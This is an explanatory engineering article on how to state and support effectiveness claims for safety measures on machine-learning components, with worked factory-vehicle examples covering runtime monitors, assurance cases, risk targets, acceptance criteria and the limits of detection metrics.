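# Effectiveness claims for safety measures on AI components: how to state them and how to support them with evidence

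## Background: AI components, safety measures and assurance cases

An AI component is part of a larger system and has learned its behaviour from data. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot. When engineers build such a component into something that can hurt people, they reduce the risk with safety measures, which range from better training data to a human supervisor. They then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an assessor will eventually ask how much each measure helps. The answer is an effectiveness claim, a true-or-false statement of how much a given measure reduces a given hazardous failure, under stated conditions and with stated confidence.

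A hazard is a situation that can end in harm, such as a car with automatic emergency braking driving on towards a pedestrian without braking. A safety-related failure is a wrong output that can lead to harm in the system, such as the network in the car's camera missing a person who stands in the lane twenty metres ahead. The network also makes plenty of mistakes that have nothing to do with this hazard. It may draw the box around a person a few pixels too wide, or overlook somebody on the far side of a field. Which wrong outputs are safety-related depends on the network, the car's speed and brakes, and the operating domain. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the designers intend the system, such as the roads, speeds and weather. Engineers often call it the operational design domain, or ODD.

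In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) traces safety-related failures through a chain of causes. Gaps in the training data or limits of the model's architecture leave the trained model with an insufficiency, a weakness such as poor recognition of silhouettes. The weakness stays hidden until an input exposes it, which Burton calls a triggering condition. An example is a person crossing in front of a low sun. The model then gives a wrong output, and harm becomes possible if nothing later in the system compensates for it. Burton reserves the term "safety-related failure" for errors that these later checks fail to catch. But judging a check also requires counting the dangerous errors that reached it, so the wider sense given above is more useful.

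Engineers can break this chain in two places. Some measures reduce the insufficiency during development. For example, the team might collect several thousand more pictures of people against a low sun and retrain the network. Other measures leave the network unchanged and handle its errors as they occur in operation. A runtime monitor might detect sun glare in an image, reject the image and make the car slow down.

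### The assurance case

Effectiveness claims are usually made in an assurance case. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the current edition of the vocabulary standard 15026-1, defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and tied to a given context. It defines a claim as a true-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a certain duration and under stated conditions. Evidence is the data the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are the statements that this reasoning accepts without support.

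The definition is demanding because it requires the argument to be sound. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and it is sound only if its premises are also true. Suppose a team claims that its monitor flags at least 90% of the pedestrians that the network misses because of low sun. The evidence is a test on recorded images, and the argument assumes that these resemble what the car will encounter on the road. If the team made all its recordings in summer and the car drives in winter, the test does not support the claim, even if the arithmetic is correct.

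Many authors draw assurance cases as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Boxes called goals contain the claims, and boxes called strategies contain the reasoning used to split a claim into smaller ones. Circles called solutions, at the bottom of the tree, point to the evidence. Separate symbols show the context and assumptions at the places where the argument relies on them.

### Effectiveness figures in conventional hardware

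Designers of safety-related electronics have made numerical effectiveness claims for decades, and they can look up many of the numbers.

The two standards that matter most here are IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Both use diagnostic coverage. *Towards an extensive set of criteria for safety and cyber-security evaluation* defines this for ISO 26262 as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate, for a single failure mode, that the safety mechanism detects or controls. The 1999 final draft of IEC 61508 Part 2 grades coverage as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%) (IEC, 1999). An annex lists mechanisms for each part of the hardware, with the highest grade a designer may normally claim for each mechanism.

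| Mechanism | What it guards | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Parity bit | Working memory | Low (60%) |
| "Walk-path" memory test | Working memory | Medium (90%) |
| Modified Hamming code | Working memory | High (99%) |
| Watchdog without time window | Program sequence | Low (60%) |
| Watchdog with time window | Program sequence | Medium (90%) |
| Watchdog with time window | Clock | High (99%) |
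| Majority voter | Processing unit | High (99%) |

The grades differ because coverage depends on both the mechanism and the kind of fault. A parity bit records whether the number of ones in a stored word is odd or even, so it detects one flipped bit but misses two. A Hamming code uses more check bits and detects more errors. A watchdog is a timer that detects when a regular signal from the program fails to arrive; with a time window, it also detects a signal that arrives too early. The watchdog with a time window appears in the table twice, with a different grade for each kind of fault.

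Each grade also comes with a list of faults, so it is clear which faults a claim of 99% coverage refers to. For working memory, a designer who claims low coverage must detect bits and addresses stuck at one value. Medium coverage adds open and short circuits and, in larger chips, bits that flip spontaneously. High coverage adds, among other things, interference between memory cells and access to the wrong address.

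Risk calculations use these figures directly. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) assumed, for illustration, a driving computer with 10⁻⁴ transient faults per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. With 60% coverage, 4 × 10⁻⁵ faults per hour go undetected, or one every 25,000 hours. With 90% coverage it is one every 100,000 hours, and with 99% one every million hours, so moving from medium (90%) to high (99%) coverage cuts undetected faults by a factor of ten. The study also let the safety mechanism itself fail, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, which this multiplication leaves out.

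ISO 26262 works the same way. *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)*, a Chinese engineering blog's commentary on Annex D of the standard's Part 5, gives the same 60, 90 and 99%. Suppliers build on these grades. Microchip's *4.1 Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* lists a chip's safety mechanisms under the annex's technique numbers, with online monitoring graded low, code protection for digital inputs and outputs medium, and test patterns high. IEC's 1999 table for input and output units graded code protection high. The two sources can disagree because the grades are conventions among experts, not measurements of a particular chip.

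IEC also qualified the grades. Each is a maximum, a designer may use an unlisted mechanism if evidence supports its claimed coverage, and following the annex does not by itself guarantee a safe system. The approach has lasted. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and IEC (2025) kept the technique tables for each type of hardware in its draft of the third edition, which is expected in early 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.

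Engineers can reuse the figures from one design to the next because hardware fails in a limited number of known ways. *HCCA-SAFE* describes the two main categories of random hardware failure in ISO 26262: permanent faults, typically a signal stuck at zero or one, and transient faults, such as a bit flipped by radiation. An engineer can inject thousands of such faults into a simulated chip and count how many the safety mechanism catches. According to *Reliability-Oriented Multi-Class Fault-Injection Acceleration for Digital Integrated Circuits*, the resulting estimates of diagnostic coverage still vary with how much of the space of possible faults the tool explores.

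### Software: prescribed methods and no failure rate

Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they come from the specification, the design or some other human step and recur whenever the same conditions recur. It is hard to assign an hourly failure rate to a bug that always occurs on one input and never on any other.

The standards therefore sort safety functions into integrity levels according to risk, and the level determines how rigorously the developers must work. In ISO 26262 the levels run from A, the lowest, to D, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes them as degrees of rigour in areas such as testing techniques and documentation. According to *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), a level A component needs statement coverage, which means that the tests must run every statement of the program at least once. A level D component needs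 modified condition/decision coverage, for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508 follows the same principle. Omron, a maker of automation equipment, tells its customers that Part 3 of the standard requires them to select software techniques according to the integrity level.

A team that has met the requirement for level D can say that it did what the profession expects, but not how many dangerous failures per hour remain or how many the extra testing removed. Most engineers accept this for ordinary software because the field has long experience with the methods and a reviewer can read the code.

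### Why learned components have no such table

AI components have neither the figures available for hardware nor the settled list of methods available for software. Neuron coverage, the apparent successor to statement coverage, is the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests activates. Nobody knows what level of it would be sufficient for a real application, and no practice or experiment links a level of 80% or 95% to a level of safety. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in vehicles, therefore has each project build its own assurance argument, on the grounds that detailed general requirements are impossible.

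Training data stand in for a detailed specification of an AI component's behaviour. As Burton points out, nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input of any but the most trivial application. This is part of the reason AI components have no closed list of faults comparable to "stuck at zero" in hardware. An engineer can name some insufficiencies, such as lack of robustness or overconfidence, but cannot show that the list is complete.

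The failures are also spread unevenly over the inputs, and nobody knows exactly how. A component's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs on which it fails, divided by the total probability of the inputs it is supposed to handle. Burton observes that the probabilities of the inputs are never perfectly known for something as complex as automated driving. Testers instead count failures in a sample, which treats all inputs as equally likely. The result is an approximation that changes with the mix of easy and hard cases in the sample.

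The same mix determines how effective a measure appears. Suppose that the pedestrian network fails on 0.1% of ordinary images and on 10% of images with a low sun, and that a dazzle monitor flags 90% of the low-sun failures and none of the other failures. An assessor wants to know the monitor's detection probability, which is the share of all safety-related failures that it flags. This is the metric closest to diagnostic coverage. The following figures are for 10,000 images.

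| Situation | Failures | Flagged | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of images have a low sun | 19.9 | 9.0 | 45% |
| 5% of images have a low sun | 59.5 | 45.0 | 76% |
| 1% low sun, after retraining cuts low-sun failures to 1% | 10.9 | 0.9 | 8% |

The monitor is identical in all three rows. It looks much more effective on a sunnier route and nearly useless beside a better network, even though the system in the last row is the safest of the three. A handbook entry that rated the dazzle monitor "medium" would therefore be wrong in nearly every setting. Hardware coverage also depends on circumstances, as with the watchdog, but those circumstances fit into a second column of the table.

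IEC's 1999 draft has a statistical route, based on operating experience, for parts that are "proven in use". It covers systematic faults and subsystems that contain software. The operating record must concern one specific configuration, under conditions of use the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. Every failure must have been detected and reported, and there must be enough operating hours to support the claimed failure rate at a confidence of at least 70%. A learned component will often fail the requirement for one specific configuration, since every retraining produces a new one.

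### Four categories of evidence

So the evidence has to come from the project itself. Burton divides it into four categories, which apply to the braking system as follows.

- **Residual failure rates.** The team measures directly how often the complete system misses a pedestrian, on a sample meant to represent the operating domain.
- **Insufficiencies.** The team looks for particular weaknesses in the model, for example how sharply its performance drops when the light changes, or whether a stated confidence of 80% really goes with a correct answer 80% of the time.
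- **Effectiveness of design-time controls.** The team shows what the additional low-sun pictures achieved.
- **Effectiveness of operation-time controls.** The team shows how many of the network's dangerous errors the dazzle monitor stops.

Direct measurement is seldom good enough to make the other three unnecessary. The lower the failure rate a team has to demonstrate, the more precise its estimate must be, and the sample never covers the whole domain. Knowing the model's weaknesses helps the team choose tests that can find failures, and knowing which errors the monitor stops helps the team work out how often the whole system will fail, given the network's errors.

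Effectiveness claims belong to the categories on design-time and operation-time controls. Design-time controls are usually harder to quantify. Teams can compare a monitor's flags with the network's errors one by one, but the effect of better training data is spread through the whole model, so they often describe how carefully they did the work instead. Software engineers also use this kind of evidence, but long experience makes it acceptable for software, and teams don't have that long experience with AI components.

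## What an effectiveness claim has to say

An effectiveness claim is a statement that a safety measure reduced risk. Teams easily confuse it with a statement that they applied the measure or that the measure changed a metric.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A driverless vehicle carries pallets through a factory hall, and a learned person detector searches its camera images for people. An encounter begins when somebody comes within ten metres of the vehicle and is in or about to enter its path. The detector misses a person if it has not reported them by the time the vehicle must start to brake. It misses 2 people per 1,000 encounters.

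When a runtime monitor detects signs that the detector is unreliable, such as blur or glare, it slows the vehicle to 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, a pressure-sensitive bumper can stop the vehicle before it injures anyone. A miss becomes hazardous if the vehicle continues towards the person at more than 0.3 metres per second. The safety target is 0.75 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters, so the monitor and braking together must keep at least 62.5% of misses (1.25 of every 2) from becoming hazardous.

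The claims "We installed the monitor" and "With the monitor rejecting blurred images, accuracy on the remaining images rises from 96% to 98%" can both be true while the risk stays the same. The first is true as soon as the software runs on the vehicle, and the second describes a metric. For example, most of the missed people may be half hidden behind pallets in sharp images, or the vehicle may slow down too late. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, treat the step from metric to risk as a hypothesis. Engineers often cannot directly observe whether a model meets its safety requirement, so they measure properties they suppose are related to it.

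For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that the chosen combination of architectural and development measures is effective, not just a record of the measures applied, as Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

### From "the monitor improves safety" to a full claim

"The monitor improves safety" would be true even if the monitor prevented only one miss in a million. It also doesn't specify the monitor's configuration. Suppose a technician raises the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 because the plant complains about needless slowdowns. The monitor now raises fewer alarms and catches fewer misses, yet every document about "the monitor" still looks correct. The claim therefore needs to include the measure's version and settings. It also needs to include the model's version. When the team retrained the network without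 changing the dazzle monitor described earlier, the monitor's detection probability fell from 45% to 8%.

If an effectiveness claim doesn't name the failure that the measure is meant to prevent, it can be based on successes that don't improve safety. Suppose the detector gives 100 wrong outputs per 1,000 encounters, of which 98 are harmless and 2 are missed people. A monitor could flag 90 of the harmless errors and neither of the misses. Its developers could truthfully report that it catches 90% of errors, although it would prevent no injuries.

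The baseline is the same system without the measure, but it is easy to overlook other differences. If the plant lowers the speed limit in the week it installs the monitor, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. Simulation makes it easier to change only the monitor. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), testers can run the same scenarios with and without a monitor, then count the critical failures it prevented and the interventions that were unnecessary.

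A figure from one operating domain may not hold in another. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors around a vision network for aircraft landing, which made errors on about 20% of the original test images. Corrupting the images raised the hazard before monitoring above that level for every type and severity tested. A claim about a factory should likewise specify the lighting, floor layout and clothing it covers.

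An effectiveness claim has to state its confidence, because otherwise a reader cannot tell a well-supported figure from a lucky one. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, which summarises Herd and Burton's *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), describes a model with a measured recall (the share of the objects present that the model finds) of 98%. The conservative estimate is 96%, or about 95% once the uncertainty about the model's calibration is included. This raises the estimated share of missed objects from 2% to 5%, two and a half times as many. A later section covers how many encounters the factory team must test to support a given confidence.

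An effectiveness claim also has to state its assumptions, especially about what the system does after an alarm. Suppose the monitor flags 70% of the misses, which is above the required 62.5%, but the vehicle slows in time after only 85% of those flags. Then only 59.5% of the misses are prevented from becoming hazardous, which leaves 0.81 per 1,000 and fails the target. The monitor would have to flag about 74% of the misses to compensate for the vehicle's failures to slow in time. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) requires evaluators to write down their safety assumptions so that they can check that the evaluation matches what the whole system requires.

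A monitor that always raises the alarm catches every miss, but it also keeps the vehicle from ever going faster than 0.3 metres per second. Guerin and colleagues therefore report the safety gain, the residual hazard and the availability cost together. In the landing study, all the monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. A reader who saw only the first number would not know how much availability the aircraft's operator lost. Needless interventions can also be dangerous. Hawkins points out that a car that stops for a stop sign that isn't there may be hit from behind.

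Finally, the claim has to include the conditions under which it lapses. Burton and Herd give three ways assumptions become invalid over time: the environment changes, somebody adapts the system to a different task, or experience in the field reveals something new about the conditions. In the factory, new dark workwear could be enough to make the claim lapse.

With all its parts in place, the claim might read as follows.

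> Monitor 2.1, with its alarm threshold at 0.5, and the vehicle's automatic slowdown together prevent at least 62.5% of person detector 3.4's misses from becoming hazardous. Without the monitor, the same vehicle at the same speed limit has 2 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters; with the monitor and slowdown, it has at most 0.75. The claim has a confidence level of 95% and covers Hall 3 with the lights on and vehicle speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. It assumes that the brakes and the bumper work and that the slowdown begins within 0.2 seconds of an alarm. The monitor causes at most two needless slowdowns per operating hour. The claim lapses if anyone changes the detector, monitor, threshold, camera, brakes, speed limit, workwear or hall layout.

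It is long, and somebody could show it to be false in a dozen ways. An assessor can work with that.

### Three ways to express the effect

Let r₀ be the rate of hazardous misses without the measure and r₁ the rate with it. Engineers express the difference in three ways.

| Effect size | Formula | Factory vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | r₀ − r₁ | 1.25 per 1,000 encounters |
| Relative reduction | (r₀ − r₁) / r₀ | 62.5% |
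| Risk reduction factor | r₀ / r₁ | 2.7 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 / (1 − relative reduction), so the two measures carry the same information, but the factor is easier to read when the reduction is large. Going from a 99% reduction to 99.9% cuts the remaining hazard to a tenth of what it was. The relative reduction rises by only 0.9 percentage points, while the factor rises from 100 to 1,000.

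You can't tell from either figure whether the result is acceptable. The four detectors below each have a different monitor but the same target of 0.75 per 1,000.

| Misses per 1,000 without monitor | Relative reduction | Risk reduction factor | Residual hazard per 1,000 | Meets target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 100 | 1.0 | No |
| 20 | 90% | 10 | 2.0 | No |
| 2 | 62.5% | 2.7 | 0.75 | Yes |
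| 0.8 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.72 | Yes |

The most impressive monitor in the table fails, even though the least impressive one passes. In the landing study, rejecting half of the error sources gives a risk reduction factor of about 2 but still leaves errors on roughly one image in ten.

A relative reduction is therefore only as useful as the baseline it is applied to, and that baseline is an estimate. If the factory detector actually misses 2.5 people per 1,000 encounters, a monitor that achieves exactly the claimed 62.5% reduction leaves 0.94 misses per 1,000, which does not meet the target. The team must either support the baseline with the same confidence as the reduction, or measure the residual hazard directly and make the claim about that instead.

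### The safety contract

Burton and Herd put safety requirements for learned components into the form of a contract. For an input i, let A(i) mean that the assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the system hold. Let M(i) be the model's output and G(i, M(i)) the guarantee that this output must fulfil. The ideal contract is:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

No realistic model fulfils this for every input. Burton and Herd therefore replace it with a probability, in which each input counts according to how often it occurs in the operating domain:

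P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest acceptable probability of success. For the factory vehicle, with the monitor and brakes treated as part of M, the guarantee is that the vehicle does not keep driving towards an undetected person faster than 0.3 metres per second. AC is 1 − 0.00075, so the guarantee must hold in at least 99.925% of encounters. Nobody can prove this with certainty, so the contract also needs a level of confidence that the condition is met. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) calculates this confidence with Subjective Logic, which represents belief, disbelief and lack of evidence separately.

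The contract has a guarantee, a quantitative target, assumptions and a confidence, and an effectiveness claim needs all four. But a contract describes only the system with its measures in place, so a vehicle could fulfil it without any help from the monitor. The effectiveness claim adds the measure, the baseline and the size of the effect. It should also include the loss of availability, which a contract about missed people does not cover. According to Burton, each safety goal may need its own set of guarantees. A vehicle whose load can topple under sharp braking needs a second contract for false alarms.

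An effectiveness claim can easily omit the failure rate it permits. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) describes a network trained to classify German traffic signs. The paper's contract guarantees that the network does not miss construction signs, assuming that the camera works correctly and the weather is within specification. The supporting evidence is a recall of 98%, so the network missed 2% of the signs and the guarantee, read literally, is false. The guarantee needs to state a permitted miss rate before any test can support it.

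The same contract has a part that most claims lack. Alongside the claim about what happens when the assumptions hold, Herd and colleagues require a "resilience claim" about what happens when they fail. In their example, the system detects the violation and switches the function off. The law of total probability explains why this matters:

P(G) = P(A) · P(G | A) + P(not A) · P(G | not A)

Suppose the factory vehicle exactly meets its target of 0.75 hazardous misses per 1,000 while the lights are on, but 1% of encounters happen in the dark, where 50 misses per 1,000 become hazardous. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 50, or about 1.24 per 1,000, which is well above the target even though only one encounter in a hundred falls outside the assumptions. If a light sensor stops the vehicle in nine out of ten of the dark encounters, the rate falls to 0.79, which is still slightly too high.

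### Apportioning a system target

Engineers usually derive a limit like the 0.75 from the harm that the whole system may cause, by working out how much of it each part may contribute. Suppose the plant allows each vehicle one collision with a person in ten years. A vehicle has 20,000 encounters a year, and when it drives on towards someone it hasn't detected, the person steps aside in all but one case in 150. Each vehicle may then have 150 hazardous misses in ten years, or 15 a year. Over 20,000 encounters, that is 0.75 per 1,000.

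The target therefore depends on how pedestrians behave. If people get used to the vehicles and stop watching them, so that one in 75 fails to step aside, the target halves to 0.375 and the monitor has to prevent 81% of the misses instead of 62.5%.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment classes the loss or malfunction of the warning as minor, so it may occur up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, limits failures to detect signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this, assuming two signs on an average flight of four hours. The learned component may therefore fail to confirm a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

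The component receives twelve images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the images are independent, as Pai assumes, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of single images without exceeding the budget. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which by the binomial formula gives about 5 unconfirmed signs per 100,000, well within the budget.

A requirement of 90% recall per image, which sounds lax for an aircraft, is sufficient if the network's errors on different images are independent. But successive images of one sign share conditions such as dirt on the sign and the sun behind it, so the errors can cluster. If all twelve images succeed or fail together, the same network misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. Anybody who adopts a per-image target derived this way therefore also needs evidence about how the errors cluster.

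A more basic objection is that aviation guidance, like the standards for industry and road vehicles, assigns no failure probability to software. Pai accepts that a trained network's failures are as systematic as those of other software, but argues that its inputs arrive with certain frequencies, so its wrong outputs do too. This answer is reasonable as long as the input frequencies are known.

Hawkins derives a requirement for detecting stop signs in a similar way. The vehicle's safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs expected over that distance gives the permitted probability of missing a sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, and the car needs enough distance to stop, so the component must correctly detect the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

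*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also uses fault trees to divide a system's target among its components. It calls the division non-trivial and requires a separate claim that the fault tree analysis is sufficient. Requiring this claim is sensible because a cause missing from the tree gets no share of the target, however often it occurs.

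### Criteria for acceptable risk

Apportioning starts from a tolerable level of harm, which in the factory is one collision per vehicle in ten years. Four criteria are commonly used to justify such a level, and they can lead to very different numbers.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) compares a technical system with the risk of death that people already face, and requires that the system not add significantly to it. Most existing products follow functional safety standards built on this idea. MEM gives a fixed limit that does not depend on how good competing products are. But the limit is very low, and a learned component may be unable to meet it even where it would replace something more dangerous. A criterion based on deaths is also poorly suited to systems that mainly risk injury, such as a factory vehicle whose most likely harm is a broken ankle.

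GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. This avoids a debate about absolute risk. But engineers often use AI for tasks that no earlier technology could do, and in those cases no comparable system exists.

Positive risk balance extends the comparison to human performance. For automated driving, the ISO report TR 4804 includes the expectation that automated vehicles cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. This target is usually easier to meet than MEM, but it requires good data on human performance, and an average can hide a transfer of risk. For example, a fleet that halved crashes between cars but hit more cyclists could still meet the target.

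In the factory, the choice between these criteria changes the target. Suppose forklift drivers there hit somebody once in eight truck-years. One collision in ten years is then a modestly positive risk balance. But the plant may also own older driverless vehicles that use laser scanners, stop for every obstacle and have never hit anyone. If GAMAB were applied with those as the reference, the new vehicle would need a far stricter target, and the monitor that looked sufficient would fall short. The older vehicles are safer than the forklifts but less useful, because they stop so often that the plant still needs forklifts. The assurance case should state which criterion it uses and why, since testing cannot settle which one is right.

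The fourth criterion, ALARP, requires the remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the developer must keep adding measures as long as they reduce the risk at a reasonable cost. It sets no fixed number, and what is reasonable changes with the technology, which suits a field where this year's best method may be obsolete next year. But a developer's best may not be good enough. If the best available classifier misreads one stop sign in 200, a car that relies on it alone will regularly ignore other people's right of way. ALARP therefore applies only below an upper limit of tolerable risk.

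### One branch for the target and one for everything practicable

Once a team has met a fixed target, the target gives it no reason to install a cheap additional safeguard. Under ALARP, a team may do everything practicable and still have a dangerous product. To address both weaknesses, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) and KANBrief (2022), a German newsletter on occupational safety standards, propose splitting the assurance case near the top into two branches. One contains the claim that the component meets a quantitative target with a stated confidence, and the other contains the claim that its safety measures have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

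Each phase of development then supplies evidence to one branch or to both.

| Phase | Branch for the fixed target | Branch for what is practicable |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the target and the operating domain | Guides the later work |
| Construction | None | Training measures, continued until the gains level off |
| Analysis | None | Finds weaknesses and shows when the gains level off |
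| Testing | Failure rate on fresh, representative data, with a confidence | None |
| Operation | Detects use outside the intended domain | Collects data for improvements and handles uncertain cases |

The empty cells help prevent the common mistake of using evidence for a claim it cannot support. A careful training process does not show that the factory detector misses only 2 people per 1,000, because the team is fitting the model at that stage, not testing it independently. The final test does not rule out that the team could have done better at little cost. The team also cannot reuse data from the analysis phase as test data, because it chose the model to do well on that data.

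The branch for what is practicable also covers measures for which no threshold can be justified. The team can calculate the monitor's threshold of 62.5% from the baseline and the target because the monitor acts directly on the detector's misses. No similar calculation shows how many training pictures are enough or how long to search for better training settings. For such measures, the proposal is to track what each step achieves and stop when the gain no longer justifies the cost.

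Suppose the factory team buys training pictures in batches for €20,000 each. On the analysis data, successive batches reduce the misses per 1,000 encounters from 2.4 to 2.1 and then to 2.0, and the trend suggests that the next would reduce them to 1.99. The plant runs ten vehicles for ten years, with two million encounters in total. The step from 2.1 to 2.0 avoids 200 misses, but the monitor would have dealt with 125 of them anyway. One in 150 misses that the monitor doesn't deal with ends in a collision, so avoiding the other 75 prevents half a collision on average, at €40,000 per collision prevented. The next batch would cost €400,000 per collision prevented. If the company's limit is €100,000, it stops buying batches once the rate reaches 2.0.

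The calculation is only as good as its inputs. Somebody has to put a price on an injury, and the person who pays for the pictures is not the one who gets hurt. The misses may also have levelled off only because the team kept buying the same kind of picture. A batch showing people half hidden behind pallets might have cut the misses to 1.5. The reasoning is partly circular, since a cost-benefit rule needs estimates of how effective the available measures are, and the rule was used because those estimates were lacking. A critic can always reply that the field knows too little about AI safety measures to call any combination the best practicable one.

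The target branch can also be challenged, because there is little practical experience with numerical targets for learned components. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* adds that existing arguments for such targets rely mainly on statistical testing and treat other contributions at most qualitatively. Operational data can strengthen both branches over time, but they only become available after the first vehicles are already driving among people.

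The two branches can also require different amounts of work. At 2 misses per 1,000, the factory detector has reached the company's cost limit of €100,000 per collision prevented, but the target is 0.75, so the plant must add the monitor even if it exceeds that limit. If the company will not pay for it, the vehicle stays out of the hall. ALARP still applies once the monitor has brought the rate down to 0.75, so a €500 warning light that makes more people step aside would be worth installing even though the target no longer requires it.

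## Choosing a metric that tracks the hazard

A metric can stand in for a hazard only if the safety-related failure it represents becomes rarer in the system concerned when the metric improves. Burton asks researchers who propose safety methods to demonstrate both that the methods evaluate some property of the model and that they reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures.

Most standard metrics for object detectors are averages over all the objects in a test set, and an average can improve while the hazard grows. Here are two invented versions of the factory vehicle's detector, tested on pictures of 10,000 people.

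| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People missed far from the vehicle's path | 380 | 260 |
| People missed in the path, at the loading gate | 20 | 40 |
| Recall for all 10,000 people | 96% | 97% |
| Recall for the 200 people at the gate | 90% | 80% |

The new version has better recall but twice as many dangerous misses. Recall counts a person at the far wall the same as a person in front of the vehicle, and only 2% of the people are at the gate, where daylight dazzles the camera. Reporting results for the gate separately would reveal the problem, but a team can only do this for conditions it has thought of.

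Metrics for road vehicles have the same weakness. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car ten metres ahead on a collision course. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models that steer directly from camera images can have identical prediction error but differ dramatically in how well they drive.

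### Overlap and containment

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. It is 0 if the boxes don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly.

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show that a more dangerous box can have a higher IoU. Suppose a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, an area of 4,000 pixels. Box A covers only the left three quarters of the person, so its IoU is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. Box B covers the whole person and an equal area of background, so its IoU is 4,000/8,000, or 0.5. Box A is more dangerous despite its higher IoU because it leaves out a quarter of the person.

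| Box | Width × height | Shared area / total area | IoU | Covers the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 × 100 | 3,000 / 4,000 | 0.75 | No |
| B | 80 × 100 | 4,000 / 8,000 | 0.50 | Yes |
| A, enlarged | 57 × 120 | 4,000 / 6,840 | 0.58 | Yes |

Suppose the vehicle's motion planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, treats everything outside a box as free space and keeps no margin. With box A, it may drive into the uncovered quarter of the person, while with box B it cannot hit them. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box fully contains the correct box. That definition suits this planner, but if the planner kept half a metre away from every box, box A might be just as safe as box B.

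The definition also suggests a safety measure. Instead of retraining the network, Cheng and colleagues add a processing step that enlarges every box:

1. For each predicted box in the training data that leaves part of a pedestrian uncovered, the team calculates how much wider and taller the box would have to be to cover the whole label.
2. It stores the largest width ratio and the largest height ratio. In the paper's illustration, three boxes need width ratios of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and height ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, so the stored values are 1.9 and 1.2.
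3. In operation, the software multiplies the width of every predicted box by 1.9 and its height by 1.2.

Enlarging box A makes it safe but lowers its IoU from 0.75 to 0.58, as the last row of the table shows. A test that accepted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7 would pass the dangerous box and fail the safe one.

### What the proof needed

Cheng and colleagues then tried to prove that the measure works. They began with a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which two pieces of evidence supported the goal that the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in the operating domain. They translated the diagram into logic and checked the reasoning with PVS, a program for machine-checked proofs. The proof failed. It succeeded after they added two premises, E3 and E4:

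- E1: Whatever is true of the network's behaviour on all the training data is also true in the whole operating domain.
- E2: On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.
- E3: On the training data, the labels always enclose the actual pedestrians.
- E4: If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E2, E3 and E4 together imply that the enlarged boxes cover the actual pedestrians in the training data, and E1 extends this to the operating domain. E4 follows from geometry, but E3 depends on how the annotators drew the labels and can be false. If an annotator left a pedestrian's outstretched arm outside the label, an enlarged box could cover the label but not the arm. The original diagram looked complete without E3, so a reviewer could easily have approved it. A later section treats label errors statistically.

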